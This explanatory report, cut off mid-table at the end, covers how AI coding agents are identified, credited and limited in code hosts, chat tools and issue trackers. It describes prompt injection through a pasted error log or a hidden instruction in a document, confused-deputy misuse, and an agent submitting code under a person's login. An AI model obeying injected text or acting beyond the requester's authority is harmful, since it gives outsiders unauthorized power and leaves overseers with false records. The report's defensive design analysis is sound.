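# Identity and authorization for AI agents in code hosting, chat and issue-tracking tools

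## What do code hosts, chat tools and issue trackers record about who acted?

Software teams keep most of their shared work in three kinds of online tool. Code hosts, such as GitHub, store the code and its history, issue trackers hold bug reports and tasks, and chat tools, such as Slack, hold the team's conversations about both. Their makers designed them for people, each with an account and a login, but AI agents now use them too. An agent is a language model that has been given the means to read and change things in other systems. It can take a request from a chat message, write the code and submit the change to the team.

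GitHub's own agent, Copilot, is a convenient example because GitHub documents its behaviour in some detail. In August, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of a new Slack integration for it. When a person types @GitHub in a conversation, Copilot can answer questions about the code, create an issue, write a fix in an isolated cloud environment and open a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes that the team discusses and reviews before adding it to the main code. Slack and GitHub each record who did what, but some of those records are based on a login and others on text that anyone could have typed.

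### One bug report, from message to merge

Suppose Ruth, who works in customer support and has no access to the code, writes in a team channel that the export button produces an empty file. Owen, a developer with write access to the repository (the project's store of code and history), replies in the thread, mentions @GitHub and asks for a fix. Owen is the requester, the person whose message started the agent.

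Slack stores each message with the channel ID, the sender's user ID, the text and a timestamp, according to its *message event* page. When a message mentions an app, the notification sent to the app also includes the writer's user ID, according to Slack's *app_mention event* page. GitHub's app therefore receives Owen's ID and doesn't have to rely on his display name. The record of what people wrote is weaker, because an edited message shows who edited it and when but no longer includes the original text. The GitHub app reads the conversation when the request is made, according to its listing in Slack's app directory. If Ruth rewrites her report an hour later, a colleague who then opens the thread will see different text from what the agent read.

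The app's replies also appear in the thread, and Slack marks them with a bot ID. A bot's message can also carry a name and icon that override the defaults, according to Slack's *bot_message message* page, so the ID is the one to check.

A Slack ID does not identify a GitHub account, so Owen has to link the two accounts once. The app then stores his GitHub user ID, his Slack user ID and an encrypted GitHub access token. In a direct message, Copilot uses the permissions of his personal account, as GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack* explains. In a channel or group thread, it creates issues and pull requests under its own identity, the Copilot app. The acting identity is the account under which a tool records the agent's action. Owen wrote in a channel, so here it is the Copilot app.

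Copilot first turns the complaint into an issue. (This example uses GitHub's built-in tracker; separate trackers such as Jira have their own accounts and records.) The issue shows the app as its author, and Ruth's name appears only if the agent writes it into the text. A GitHub issue record can also state the author's relationship to the repository, such as "OWNER" in a sample record that GitHub publishes. GitHub notifies other programs of the new issue through a webhook, an automatic notice sent when something happens. Most of these notices have a "sender" field, but GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* warns developers not to assume that it identifies the person responsible. If GitHub cannot resolve a user, it fills the field with a placeholder account called "ghost".

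The agent then researches the repository, plans the fix and changes the code on a branch, a separate line of work, according to GitHub's guidance on responsible use. It saves the result as a commit, a snapshot of the code with a message, a date and names attached. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* states that commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as the co-author. Since March 2026, each commit has also linked to the session logs, where a reader can trace why the agent made the change, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) reports that the agent has added a cryptographic signature to each commit since April. Before then, it could not work in repositories that accept only signed commits. GitHub states the co-author rule for the agent in general and makes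 no exception for Slack channels. If the rule applies there too, the app is the author of Owen's pull request, while the commits inside it name Owen as co-author.

Hanna, another developer, reviews the pull request. GitHub stores her review as a set of comments with an overall state, such as approval, and ties it to her account. The merge gate, the rules that the code host enforces at that point, determines whether the change can join the main code. Because a pull request from a shared channel doesn't belong to a person, GitHub requires one more approval than usual if the repository already requires at least one. If Owen's team normally requires one, Hanna's approval alone is not enough. The August announcement presents the extra approval as something administrators can require, but according to the documentation it is on by default. Somebody then merges the change, and GitHub logs that person's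 account. The notes for the next release credit the fix to both Owen and Copilot. Until June 2026 they would have credited only Copilot, as the before-and-after example in GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) shows.

This one fix involves seven identities.

| Identity | In Owen's request | What the record rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Owen | His Slack login, and the link between his Slack and GitHub accounts |
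| Agent | Copilot, acting as the Copilot app | GitHub's control of its own app |
| Owner of the credential | The Copilot app; in a direct message, Owen | A secret that GitHub checks |
| Commit author | Copilot, with Owen as co-author | Text in the commit, which a signature backs in this case |
| Committer | Whoever or whatever last applied the commit | Text in the commit |
| Pushing account | The account whose credential GitHub accepted when the commit arrived | GitHub's check of that credential |
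| Reviewer | Hanna | Her GitHub login |

### Author, committer and pushing account

Git, the version-tracking program that GitHub builds on, stores two names as text in every commit, an author and a committer. A participant in the mailing-list thread *The difference between author and committer* quotes the handbook *Pro Git*, which defines the author as the person who wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. If Owen sends Hanna a patch and she applies it, he is the author and she is the committer. Anyone who later rebases the commit, replaying it on top of newer code, creates a new commit and becomes its committer.

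The author and committer names in a Git commit come from settings on the computer where the commit is made, and Git does not check them. Git's FAQ advises people to enter their personal name but adds that the setting has no effect on authenticating to remote services. In a 2019 documentation patch, brian m. carlson proposed saying that Git neither enforces nor requires any particular form of name. The email address is also free text. Yet people see these details first, since the standard history command prints the author's name and email above the date, as the sample output in Git's *Viewing the Commit History* shows.

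GitHub then makes the text look more reliable than it is. It compares the email address in the commit with those on its users' accounts and links the commit to the account that matches. The link doesn't give the account's owner access to the repository, as GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* points out, and it isn't evidence that the owner wrote the commit. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a January 2026 commit that an impostor made with the name, email address and profile link of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel.

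Sending commits to the host is a separate step, called a push, and the host checks the identity of whoever pushes without using the name in the commit. Git may ask for a username and password, for instance, before it accesses a remote repository, as Git's manual page on credentials explains. GitHub keeps a history of pushes and merges that associates each one with an authenticated user, and anyone with read access can filter it by person, as described in GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. Before this view arrived in May 2023, users had to contact GitHub's support staff to see the pushes to a repository, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023).

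So a commit's author field may read "Owen" even though the commit was pushed from Hanna's account. This isn't in itself a sign of fraud, since developers routinely push one another's commits. But GitHub has authenticated only the account that pushed the commit, not the person named as its author.

A signature on a Copilot commit gives good grounds to believe that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. But according to ramimac.me, a commit's signature covers the committer and not every contributor. Owen signed nothing, so his name as co-author is only as reliable as GitHub's own record of who started the task.

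Authenticated pushes also have a limit. They show whose credential the host received, but not who or what was using it. In *The Attribution Problem*, kody-w describes a pull request that added 338 lines of code to another developer's project and was merged into the main code on January 25, 2026. His account had opened it and his name was on the commits, but he had not written any of the code and heard about it weeks later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been running on his computer, where it picked up his Git settings and worked while logged in as him. The pull request's description did include the words "Generated with Claude Code". This is one man's blog post about his own account, but the mechanism is not unusual and involved no forgery.

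### The security terms, applied to Owen's request

Authentication means establishing which account or program is making a request. Slack does this when Owen logs in, and GitHub does it again when the agent's commits arrive. Authorization means deciding whether that account or program may do what it asks. GitHub lets someone start Copilot on a coding task from Slack, or redirect it partway through, only if they have write access to every repository in the session, which can include up to 11. Slack has authenticated both Owen and Ruth, but only Owen has the write access that GitHub requires.

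A credential is a secret or signed statement, such as a key or token, that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. One example is the access token that GitHub's app stored when Owen linked his accounts. A thief who copied this token could do whatever it permits in Owen's name, without knowing his password.

Delegation means giving an agent limited authority to act for someone while both remain identifiable. A commit with Copilot as author and Owen as co-author identifies both, but kody-w's pull request does not, because the same account appears in every field. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sets a strict limit on authority, requiring the set of permitted actions to narrow each time authority passes from one party to the next. If Copilot handed part of Owen's job to a second agent, that agent should be able to do only what its part requires.

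A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access and is led to use it for someone who lacks that access. Suppose Ruth adds to the thread that the customer would also like a higher download limit, and the agent raises the limit in the code while repairing the export button. Owen had write access and the agent was allowed to edit the file, but Ruth has, through the agent, changed code she has no permission to change, perhaps without meaning to.

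Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a customer could plant a sentence that reads like an order to the agent in an error log, and Ruth could paste in the log without noticing it. If the agent obeys, it becomes a confused deputy, this time for someone outside the company.

### Why an agent complicates the picture

Older integrations raised some of these problems, but a bot that posts test results to a channel does the same few things whatever people write around it. Copilot, by contrast, bases its work on the whole thread. GitHub lets anyone in the conversation contribute input, but allows only people with write access to steer. It can enforce this rule where it has an account to check, such as when somebody starts a session. Within the thread, input and steering differ mainly in wording. Ruth's "the customer would also like a higher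 limit" could be either, and the language model has to judge which.

Owen could have sent a direct message, which GitHub suggests to people who want to limit the context. The agent would then have read less text from other people, but it would have acted with the permissions of Owen's own account, which creates a different risk.

The agent also chooses its own steps. Owen asked for a working export button and named no files. His authority to make the request is clear enough, but it is much less clear that he approved each thing the agent did to fulfil it. Otsuka and colleagues argue that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies an agent's identity cannot guarantee what it will do. A human colleague's login doesn't guarantee next week's work either, but they would reply that a person has a continuous existence and a legal standing behind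 the account, whereas an agent has no legal personhood and borrows its identity from a person or an organization. They conclude that designers cannot build identity systems for agents by extending the ones made for humans. That seems too strong for code hosting, where GitHub has improved the record of who acted with co-author lines, app identities and an extra approval, although these measures do not make the agent's next step easier to predict.

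An agent that serves a whole team needs enough access for the team's most demanding requests, which is more than many of the people writing to it have. Some organizations add to the problem by giving several agents the same key. The host can then confirm that the key is valid but cannot tell which agent used it, or for whom. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures from another source, according to which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right. These percentages are second-hand and deserve some caution.

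### False identity and outdated permission

A spoofed identity is a name, address or account that someone uses to make an action seem to come from someone else. In Owen's team, it could be his name and email address on a commit he didn't make. An agent that trusts the author field would treat that commit as his work.

Stale authorization is the use of a permission or approval after the person, object, purpose or period it was meant for has changed. It would occur if the agent kept relying on Owen's access to change code after he left the team, or if a merge relied on Hanna's approval of an earlier version of the fix.

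## Under whose name should an agent act, and whose permissions should limit it?

Copilot acted as its own app when Owen asked in a channel, but would have used his permissions if he had asked in a direct message. Every team that brings in an agent has to decide which account appears in the records and whose permissions limit the work. The answers can differ, so an agent can put its own name on a change and still be unable to do anything Owen couldn't do himself. That combination is the easiest to defend.

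### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent log in as Owen. The log then shows only Owen, which is how kody-w became the recorded author of code he hadn't written. If Owen denies making a change, the log can't show whether he or the agent made it. The agent can also reach everything Owen can. It needs one repository to repair an export button, but his account may give it access to thirty, along with any settings he administers.

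A shared service account belongs to no person, and several agents or scripts use it. As with a shared key, the log can't show which of them acted, or for whom. The account's access tends to grow because it has to cover what every program using it needs. Responsibility falls on whoever set it up, though that person may never have seen the request that caused the trouble. Under GitHub's terms of service, for example, the person who sets up a machine account accepts the terms on its behalf and remains responsible for what it does (Farrag and Saber, 2026, *Where Accountability Lives*).

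Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, offers both arrangements for automations, which are jobs that an agent runs without a new request each time. According to Farrag and Saber, an automation first runs under the login of the person who configured it. Once someone promotes it to "Team Owned", it runs under a service account shared by the team's automations, so the same job can appear under a person's name before the promotion and a generic name afterward.

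Giving the agent an account that nothing else uses makes the log much easier to read. An administrator can see what the agent did, and can reduce or remove its access without touching anybody's login. But the log doesn't show who asked for a particular change, so someone has to look for the original task or message. Farrag and Saber found that assigning a task leaves some record in all four of the coding tools they studied, so this search is often possible. The agent also has the same access whoever makes the request, so unless something else checks, Ruth's request would run with the same permissions as Owen's. The administrator who granted that access can answer for how broad it is.

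The remaining arrangement keeps the agent's own account and adds the requester's name to each action. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes one version, for companies on its enterprise plan. An entry includes a field marking the actor as an AI agent, a "user" field for the person who initiated the event and, if a session produced the event, the session's ID. If Owen assigned an issue to Copilot on GitHub itself, an administrator could see that Copilot had opened the pull request at Owen's request. Owen can then be held responsible for the request, and the administrator for the access the agent had when carrying it out.

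Recording Owen's name in the log does not by itself restrict the agent to what Owen may do. The agent could change a repository that Owen has never been able to open, and the log could still correctly show his name beside the change. A token that carries both Owen's identity and the agent's lets the receiving system check both before it carries out the request.

### How products attribute the work

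Farrag and Saber compared four coding agents: Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They collected 121 documents, including product documentation, platform controls and terms of service. Their findings reflect what the companies had published as of August 16, 2026. They did not test the products, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. They acknowledge that pages are easy to miss, and later readers refuted five of their eight claims that something was undocumented.

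Copilot, with its signed commits and human co-author, follows the last of the four arrangements, and GitHub's current documentation still describes it this way.

Devin, Cognition's coding agent, commits under its own bot account, but comments that a person writes through Devin's review interface appear under that person's GitHub identity. This division is sensible because the account matches the author.

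Claude Code, by contrast, replies to reviewers' comments under the GitHub account of the person it works for, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote the reply. On commits, it adds a co-author line that names the model. Farrag and Saber found three settings that together can remove all of this attribution.

A label is enough for a careful human reader, but software that looks only at usernames will miss it. If Claude Code answers a comment as Owen, such software will take the answer for a new comment from Owen. The software vendor Aident describes this problem in *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?* and advises developers to check the text for the label instead of filtering comments by author. That works as long as the label is there, but anyone who can write as Owen can also leave it out or type it by hand.

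Cursor signs the commits its cloud agents make, and GitHub shows a badge confirming that they came from Cursor. According to Farrag and Saber, Cursor's documentation does not state whether the person or the agent is the commits' author.

Copilot commits list the human as co-author, while Claude Code commits list the agent. Git's documentation explains how to add co-author lines but not how to credit an agent, so someone reading the history later has to know which tool made a commit to interpret its co-author line.

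Anthropic uses different arrangements in different products. Claude Tag, its agent for Slack, is in public beta and opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that in a shared channel, the agent works with tools and context that belong to the workspace, so it needs accounts that an administrator sets up for the workspace. Using one member's login would make little sense for an agent that takes work from many people.

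The drawback is that the requester becomes harder to find. In Anthropic's example of a bug fix, the pull request links back to the Slack thread, where a reader can see who asked. But the link helps only people who can open the thread, and only while nobody has edited the request. Anthropic also warns Slack administrators that when a member uses certain buttons to bring Claude into a channel, Slack's audit log records that the Claude app joined but not who invited it.

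### What the agent, the requester and the task all allow

An agent acting for someone should be able to do only what the agent, the requester and the task all allow. If A is the set of actions open to the agent's account, R the set open to the requester and T the set that the task calls for, then

allowed actions = A ∩ R ∩ T

where ∩ means "the actions that appear in both sets". Leaving out any one of the three creates a recognizable problem. Without A, an administrator cannot keep the agent away from a system that people may use. Without R, Ruth can borrow access she doesn't have. Without T, a request to repair a button carries all the power that Owen and the agent have in common.

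Suppose the team has two repositories, *app*, which contains the export button, and *billing*. The agent can read and write both. Owen can read and write *app* but cannot open *billing*. Mei, who maintains the billing system, can read and write *billing* and can read *app*. All of them, and Ruth, are in the same Slack channel. The export button now produces invoices with the wrong total, and the task is to find the cause and correct it in *app*. The agent may need to look at *billing* to understand the calculation, but it has no reason to change anything there. So

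A = {read app, write app, read billing, write billing}

T = {read app, write app, read billing}

The result depends on who types the request.

| Requester | Requester's own access (R) | Allowed under the rule | Allowed if nobody checks the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | read app, write app | read app, write app | read app, write app, read billing |
| Mei | read app, read billing, write billing | read app, read billing | read app, write app, read billing |
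| Ruth | none | none | read app, write app, read billing |

For Owen, the agent can change the button's code but can't trace the fault into *billing*. For Mei, it can trace the fault through both repositories and explain it, but someone else will have to ask for the fix. The agent can't write to *billing* even for Mei, although both of them have that permission, because the task doesn't require it. If nobody checks the requester's permissions, everyone in the channel gets the same three permissions, including Ruth, who has no access to code.

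GitHub applies a cruder version of this when it requires write access to every repository in a Slack session. Neither Owen nor Mei could start a session that covered both repositories. Owen could start one on *app* alone, but Mei, who can only read *app*, could not even get a diagnosis of it. The test is stricter than necessary for her, but it is easy to apply and does not require interpreting her words.

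The task's set of permissions is the hardest to write down, because something has to turn the sentence Owen types into a list. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) mentions a proposal by Sumanth Potti in which a language model writes the list from the prompt, but a model that misreads the request can then also set the wrong limits. A fixed template for each kind of job, such as "diagnose" or "fix in one repository", is less flexible but doesn't change with the wording of the request. Ibrahim and Li prefer to limit which resources an agent can reach, because nobody can list in advance every action it might try.

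Threads with several participants also make it hard to decide whose permissions should apply. For example, Owen starts a task, the agent reports that it cannot see *billing*, and Mei replies, "Go ahead and look." If the agent combines their access, it can read *billing* and write to *app*, which neither of them can do alone, so it could copy Mei's code into a repository that Owen can read. If it uses only the permissions they share, it can only read *app* and cannot continue the task. It is better for Mei to request the billing diagnosis as her own task and then decide which part of the answer to share with Owen.

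### The answer needs permission too

Say Mei asks in the channel why last night's invoices went out twice. The agent is allowed to read *billing* for her, and it finds the cause. It posts an explanation with the relevant lines of code in the thread, where Owen and Ruth can see it. Every read followed the rule, but the agent has still shown Owen and Ruth material from a repository they aren't allowed to read.

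The missing condition is that a reply may contain only information that everyone who can see it is allowed to have. Here Owen can read the *app* repository, Mei can read *app* and *billing*, and Ruth can read no repositories. No repository is open to all three, so the agent should not post any code in this channel. It could send Mei the details privately and say in the thread that it has done so. If Ruth left, everyone remaining could read *app*, so the agent could discuss the export button but still not *billing*.

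Applying this literally would make an agent nearly silent in any large channel. Ruth has good reason to know when the invoices will be correct, even if she isn't allowed to read the code. The people responsible for the information can allow such summaries, but the agent shouldn't make that decision for them each time it replies.

Information can escape through session logs as well as replies. According to GitHub, anyone with access to a repository can by default see its Copilot cloud sessions, and the session logs show the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. If Owen starts a task from a private channel, people outside that channel may be able to read the log. New members of a Slack channel can also usually scroll back through what the agent posted before they joined.

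Claude Tag handles audiences mainly through channel membership. An administrator creates an access bundle and attaches it to one or more places in Slack. Anthropic defines a bundle as a named set of connections, repository access and rules. A private channel can have credentials beyond those that apply across the workspace, so a legal team can keep its tools separate from the engineers'. Claude is off by default in any channel that includes a Slack guest. In channels shared with another company, it answers only where an administrator has turned it on, and its access is limited.

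If everyone in a channel is allowed to see everything in its bundle, the audience condition holds without a check on each answer, but only until somebody invites a person who isn't allowed to see it all. This also doesn't address the requester's permissions. According to Tenable, a security company, one bundle serves everyone in the channel. By default, anyone in a channel with the app can address Claude, although an administrator can restrict this to members of the organization.

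Tenable also points out that an invitation to the channel gives the invited person no new permissions. Ruth's own accounts do stay the same, but if the bundle includes write access to *billing*, she can now ask an agent with that access to make changes there. Tenable notes that organizations can reduce the risk by requiring a Claude login and a suitable role before someone may use the agent.

Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* criticizes the design because decisions that an identity team used to make about each person now depend on who is in a channel. Oasis sells products in this field and so has a commercial interest in the criticism, but its description agrees with Anthropic's own. It also reports that Anthropic has announced checks that will use both the requester's permissions and the channel's. Until those arrive, the design suits channels whose members have roughly equal access and fits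 poorly where support staff and billing engineers share a channel.

Private conversations don't always use personal permissions either. The agent handles a one-to-one message under the sender's Claude account if they have connected one. Otherwise it uses the administrator's bundles, as it does for group messages. A user who moves a sensitive request out of the channel should know which applies.

It isn't always clear who counts as the requester. According to Anthropic, Claude may answer a message that doesn't mention it if it judges that a reply is warranted, and it follows later replies in an active thread. Ruth might complain about the invoices to a colleague and find that an agent has started to investigate. It is sensible to treat her as the requester and apply her permissions, even though she didn't ask for anything. If the agent instead uses the permissions of the last person who mentioned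 it, her messages can direct what it does with that person's access.

### Handing part of the job to another agent

Agents increasingly split a task among sub-agents. Suppose Owen's agent passes the log files to one sub-agent for analysis and leaves the code to another. The rule extends naturally. Each sub-agent's authority should be the overlap between what the agent above it holds and what that agent hands over:

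D(next) = D(current) ∩ H

D is the authority held at each stage, and H is the part handed over. Owen's agent holds {read app, write app}. It gives the analyst {read app}, so the analyst can't change files. If the agent tried to give the analyst {read billing}, which it doesn't hold, the overlap would be empty, so authority can't grow at any handover.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, published a framework in June 2026 for enforcing limits of this kind. They object that the contents of ordinary access tokens stay fixed once issued, while agents hand over work and change direction as they go. Their system instead stores which person delegated to which agent, which agent delegated to which other agent, and where each is currently working. It checks this information whenever an agent asks for access.

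An agent can access a resource only if it has received authority from a user who may use that resource, the delegation covers the resource, and the agent is working in an active scope, such as a project or department, that also covers it. A delegation can have further limits. For example, it might expire after an hour or apply only inside the company network. The person granting it can forbid the agent from passing the authority on, permit a fixed number of further handovers, or require several people to agree first.

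In Ibrahim and Li's example, Alice delegates to a planning agent for a limited time. The planner lets one sub-agent read a design document and gives a separate coding agent permission to write to the repository. If the document contained a hidden instruction to push the code to production, the reading agent might try to follow it, but the push would fail because that agent has no repository access.

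This protection is useful but has a limit that the example barely covers. The reading agent reports to the planner, and the planner instructs the coding agent, which has write access. A false claim in the document could reach the coding agent this way, in an ordinary-looking summary. Ibrahim and Li specify that reading the document cannot by itself cause a push unless somebody has separately delegated repository access, but in a coding task somebody usually has delegated it.

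They support the framework with a mathematical proof. It shows that if the system lets agent *a* perform action *r* on object *o*, then there is some person *u* for whom all of the following are true:

- *u* may perform *r* on *o* under the organization's ordinary rules;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*;
- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

This prevents an agent from gaining access with no authorized human behind it. It also ends access when the last valid chain or session ends. If Owen's delegation was the only one and it expires at 5:00, a check at 5:01 will fail.

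The proof shows only that some person who delegated to the agent has the required access, and that may not be the person making the request. Suppose Owen and Mei have both delegated to the same agent, and it has an active session covering both repositories. Owen, who has no access to *billing*, asks the agent to change it. The system checks whether the agent may write to *billing* and allows the change, because Mei has access, her delegation is valid and the scope is right. It doesn't check Owen's access, so the agent is a confused deputy even though the proof is correct. To prevent this, the system could also check Owen by name, or create a separate agent identity for each request so that only one person is at the start of the chain.

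The proof doesn't require authority to narrow either. A chain in which every agent passed on all its authority would satisfy the three conditions. Ibrahim and Li say that authority must narrow along the chain, but they leave it to whoever writes the policy to define "narrower", and they list a formal treatment as future work. The definition is easy for sets of repositories, but it is harder to say whether permission to edit proposals is narrower than permission to read budgets, since neither includes the other.

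The check also protects the repository only if the agent can't bypass it. If the agent holds a key that works directly on the repository, the graph of delegations gives no protection. Speed is less of a concern. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, although the average check took 2.2 times as long as without the agents. The data were synthetic, and Ibrahim and Li verified only a small set of access decisions by hand, so the experiment provides evidence about speed but little evidence about how well a company's real policies would work.

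### Who is the requester when nobody asks?

One objection to the rule is that an agent has to act on its own authority to do scheduled work. Suppose the team wants Copilot to check for outdated software components every Monday morning. Nobody types a request on Monday, so R appears to be empty and the rule would allow nothing.

GitHub treats whoever created the schedule as the requester. It attributes an automation's code and pull requests to that person, who cannot approve them, just as people cannot approve pull requests they open themselves. This seems right, because that person decided that the job should run, chose what it would do and can turn it off. The decision came earlier than usual, but a person with known permissions still made it.

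Automations triggered by events need more care because they involve a second person. If Owen sets Copilot to investigate every new issue, a stranger can make the agent run by opening one, and the stranger's text becomes part of the agent's instructions. By default, GitHub ignores events from users without write access, and it lets the creator choose which tools the automation can use. The same problem arises when Claude Tag keeps a standing watch on a bug channel. There, it is reasonable to treat the person who set up the watch as the requester and each bug report only as input. Ruth can then trigger a draft fix without gaining any control over what the agent may change.

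The objection is stronger when a job outlasts its creator's time on the team. A weekly job shouldn't stop because its creator has moved to another department, but it also shouldn't keep using permissions the creator no longer has. Cursor's shared team account keeps the job running, but no longer under a person's name. A team could keep the job running and still attach a person's name to it by giving the job an account with only the permissions it needs, recording its current owner, and naming a new one when that person leaves.

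### Does a separate account let people off the hook?

Owen has a reason to read a commit if his name is on it, but if a bot is listed as the author, everyone can say that the bot did it. This concern is reasonable when the agent's account is the only name in the record, because someone then has to track down the person who asked for the change.

The argument for putting an agent's work under the requester's account is much weaker where the record also names the requester. GitHub goes further and treats the work as the requester's when it counts approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if Owen asks Copilot to create a pull request, his approval of it does not count towards the number that the repository requires. Putting everything under Owen's account would not make him more careful, and it would remove the record of which changes he wrote and which he only requested.

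Farrag and Saber also found that the companies' terms generally make the user responsible for an agent's output, whichever account appears on it. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output before using it. But "the user" is normally an organization, and none of the 18 policy documents Farrag and Saber collected ties responsibility to a particular step such as approving or merging. So even if the terms make Owen's company responsible, the team has to decide for itself whether Owen, Hanna or the administrator should have caught the mistake.

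People may also blame the named person too readily. Farrag and Saber use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Owen asked for a working button, but he didn't choose the files or write the code, and naming him as co-author should not suggest that he did.

The terms make the user responsible for reviewing the work, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record, in any of the four tools, that a person had done so. If Hanna reads the whole change and merges it without submitting a review, which GitHub permits unless the repository requires approvals, nothing shows that she read it. The record of who asked for the work is also partly temporary. Administrators can look up an agent's activity in GitHub's audit log for only the last 180 days. After that, the co-author line in the commit may be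 the only place where Owen's name and Copilot's still appear together.

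## How does an agent prove who it is and obtain limited access?

Owen's team can decide that the agent may change *app*, may only read *billing* and may do nothing for Ruth. But GitHub checks the token sent with each request and allows whatever that token permits, so the team's limits work only if someone builds them into the token or into a program that checks each request before it reaches GitHub.

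Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which any program with a copy can use. The damage a stolen token can do depends on its scope (the actions it permits) and how long it remains valid.

### GitHub's one-hour token

An agent with its own identity on GitHub is usually a GitHub App, a program that its developer has registered there. An administrator installs the app on certain repositories and grants it permissions, such as reading code or opening pull requests. The app's operator keeps a private key, and GitHub keeps the matching public key, which it can use to check the private key's signatures but not to produce them.

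To start work, the agent's software writes a short statement called a JSON Web Token (JWT) and signs it with a private key, which stays with the operator. According to GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, the JWT must contain the app's ID, the time of creation and an expiry time no more than ten minutes ahead. The software sends the JWT to GitHub and specifies which installation it needs to access. GitHub uses the app's ID to find the public key, checks the signature and returns an installation access token, which the agent uses for its work. This token expires after an hour.

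When requesting a token, the software can list specific repositories (up to 500) and permissions to get less access than the administrator granted. If it lists neither, the token carries the administrator's full grant, which no token can exceed. For the export button, the software should request access to *app* alone. If the agent also has to read *billing*, it needs a second token, because a token's permissions apply to all its repositories. A single token for both that allowed writing to *app* would also allow writing to *billing*.

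In the earlier notation, this request can specify the agent's limits (A) and the task's (T), but not the requester's (R), because it doesn't mention Owen. An operator who wants Ruth's requests to fail has to look up her access before asking for a token.

An agent that works under Owen's account gets its access token through OAuth, a standard that lets a person approve an app's access to an account without giving the app a password. Developers can choose access tokens that expire after eight hours, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. The app also receives a refresh token, a second secret that it can exchange for a new access token. The refresh token expires only after six months without use, so it needs at least as much protection as the access token.

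### A token for one job, and a way to trade it up

Coding agents also run inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as tests. The operator doesn't have to store a key, because GitHub creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN before each job. The token works only in the repository that contains the job's instructions and expires when the job finishes. A job can run for up to six hours on GitHub's machines and up to five days on a company's own machines, where GitHub refreshes the token for only 24 hours. The team can reduce the token's permissions in the file that defines the job, and GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* recommends granting the least access the job needs.

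When a job pushes code with this token, no other jobs start, which prevents two agents from triggering each other indefinitely. But tests set to run on every push won't run on the agent's change either, so a change with no failed tests may not have been tested at all.

Sometimes a job needs a system outside GitHub, such as a cloud provider that hosts the team's test database. The older method is to create a password at the provider and store a copy in GitHub, and the job presents the same password every time. GitHub's *About security hardening with OpenID Connect* describes a way to avoid the stored copy. OpenID Connect, or OIDC, is a standard for signed statements about identity, and the job uses one as follows:

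1. GitHub gives the job a signed statement that names its repository, the event that started it and the personal account that initiated it, among other details.
2. The job sends this statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks GitHub's signature and the expiry time, then compares the statement with conditions that the team has set.
4. If they match, the provider returns a short-lived access token of its own.

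The main condition is usually on the statement's "subject", a line of text such as `repo:example-team/app:ref:refs/heads/main`, which identifies a job on the main branch of *app*. A job started by a pull request normally has a subject ending in `pull_request`, so the provider can refuse it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* tells teams to define at least one condition, because otherwise untrusted repositories could also request access. Checking the signature would not rule them out, since GitHub signs their statements too.

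Until recently, the default subject contained only names. If the team gave up the name *example-team* and somebody else took it, the new owner could produce the same subject and pass the provider's check. For repositories created after July 15, 2026, the default subject also includes permanent ID numbers. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in to the new one, or rename or transfer the repository. The change doesn't apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run themselves.

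OIDC removes the stored password that an attacker could copy. It doesn't help if the attacker takes control of the job itself, because they can then use the job to request the provider's token as usual.

### Slack and Linear

Slack mainly distinguishes between bot tokens and user tokens. A bot token represents the app, and messages posted with it appear under the app's name. A user token represents a workspace member, so the app can see the channels that person can see, within the scopes it was granted, and anything it writes appears to come from that person. Slack's *Tokens* recommends bot tokens for most purposes, partly because they keep working after the person who installed the app leaves.

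Neither type expires unless the developer turns on token rotation. With rotation, the token lasts 12 hours, and the app renews it with a single-use refresh token, receiving a new refresh token each time. Developers can't turn rotation off again, so Slack's *Using token rotation* suggests testing it first.

Slack also has workflow tokens, which last 15 minutes or until the current step ends. They give the bot what Slack calls "borrowed visibility". If Owen starts a workflow in a private channel, the bot may be able to see that channel without being a member, because Owen is one. This adds Owen's access to the bot's, whereas the rule A ∩ R ∩ T would limit the bot to what both can see. The borrowed access covers only the channel where the workflow started or one selected in the workflow's form, and it doesn't let the bot act as Owen.

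Linear, an issue tracker, also uses OAuth. By default, the issues and comments an app creates appear under the name of the person who authorized it. Developers can instead attribute them to the app, an option that Linear's *OAuth actor authorization* describes as particularly useful for agents. The scopes range from "comments:create", which permits only new comments, to "admin", which Linear tells developers never to request unless they absolutely need it. Two further scopes, both opt-in according to Linear's *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*, let people assign issues to the agent or mention it in comments.

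When a person authorizes an app in Linear, the app receives an access token that lasts 24 hours and a refresh token that lasts 30 days. A program that runs without a person present can instead use "client credentials", exchanging the app's own ID and secret for a token. That token lasts 30 days and at first gives access to every public team in the workspace, according to Linear's *OAuth 2.0 authentication*.

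| Credential | Represents | Lifetime | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub App's JWT | The app | Up to 10 minutes | Proves the app's identity and obtains other tokens |
| GitHub installation token | The app | 1 hour | Repositories and permissions |
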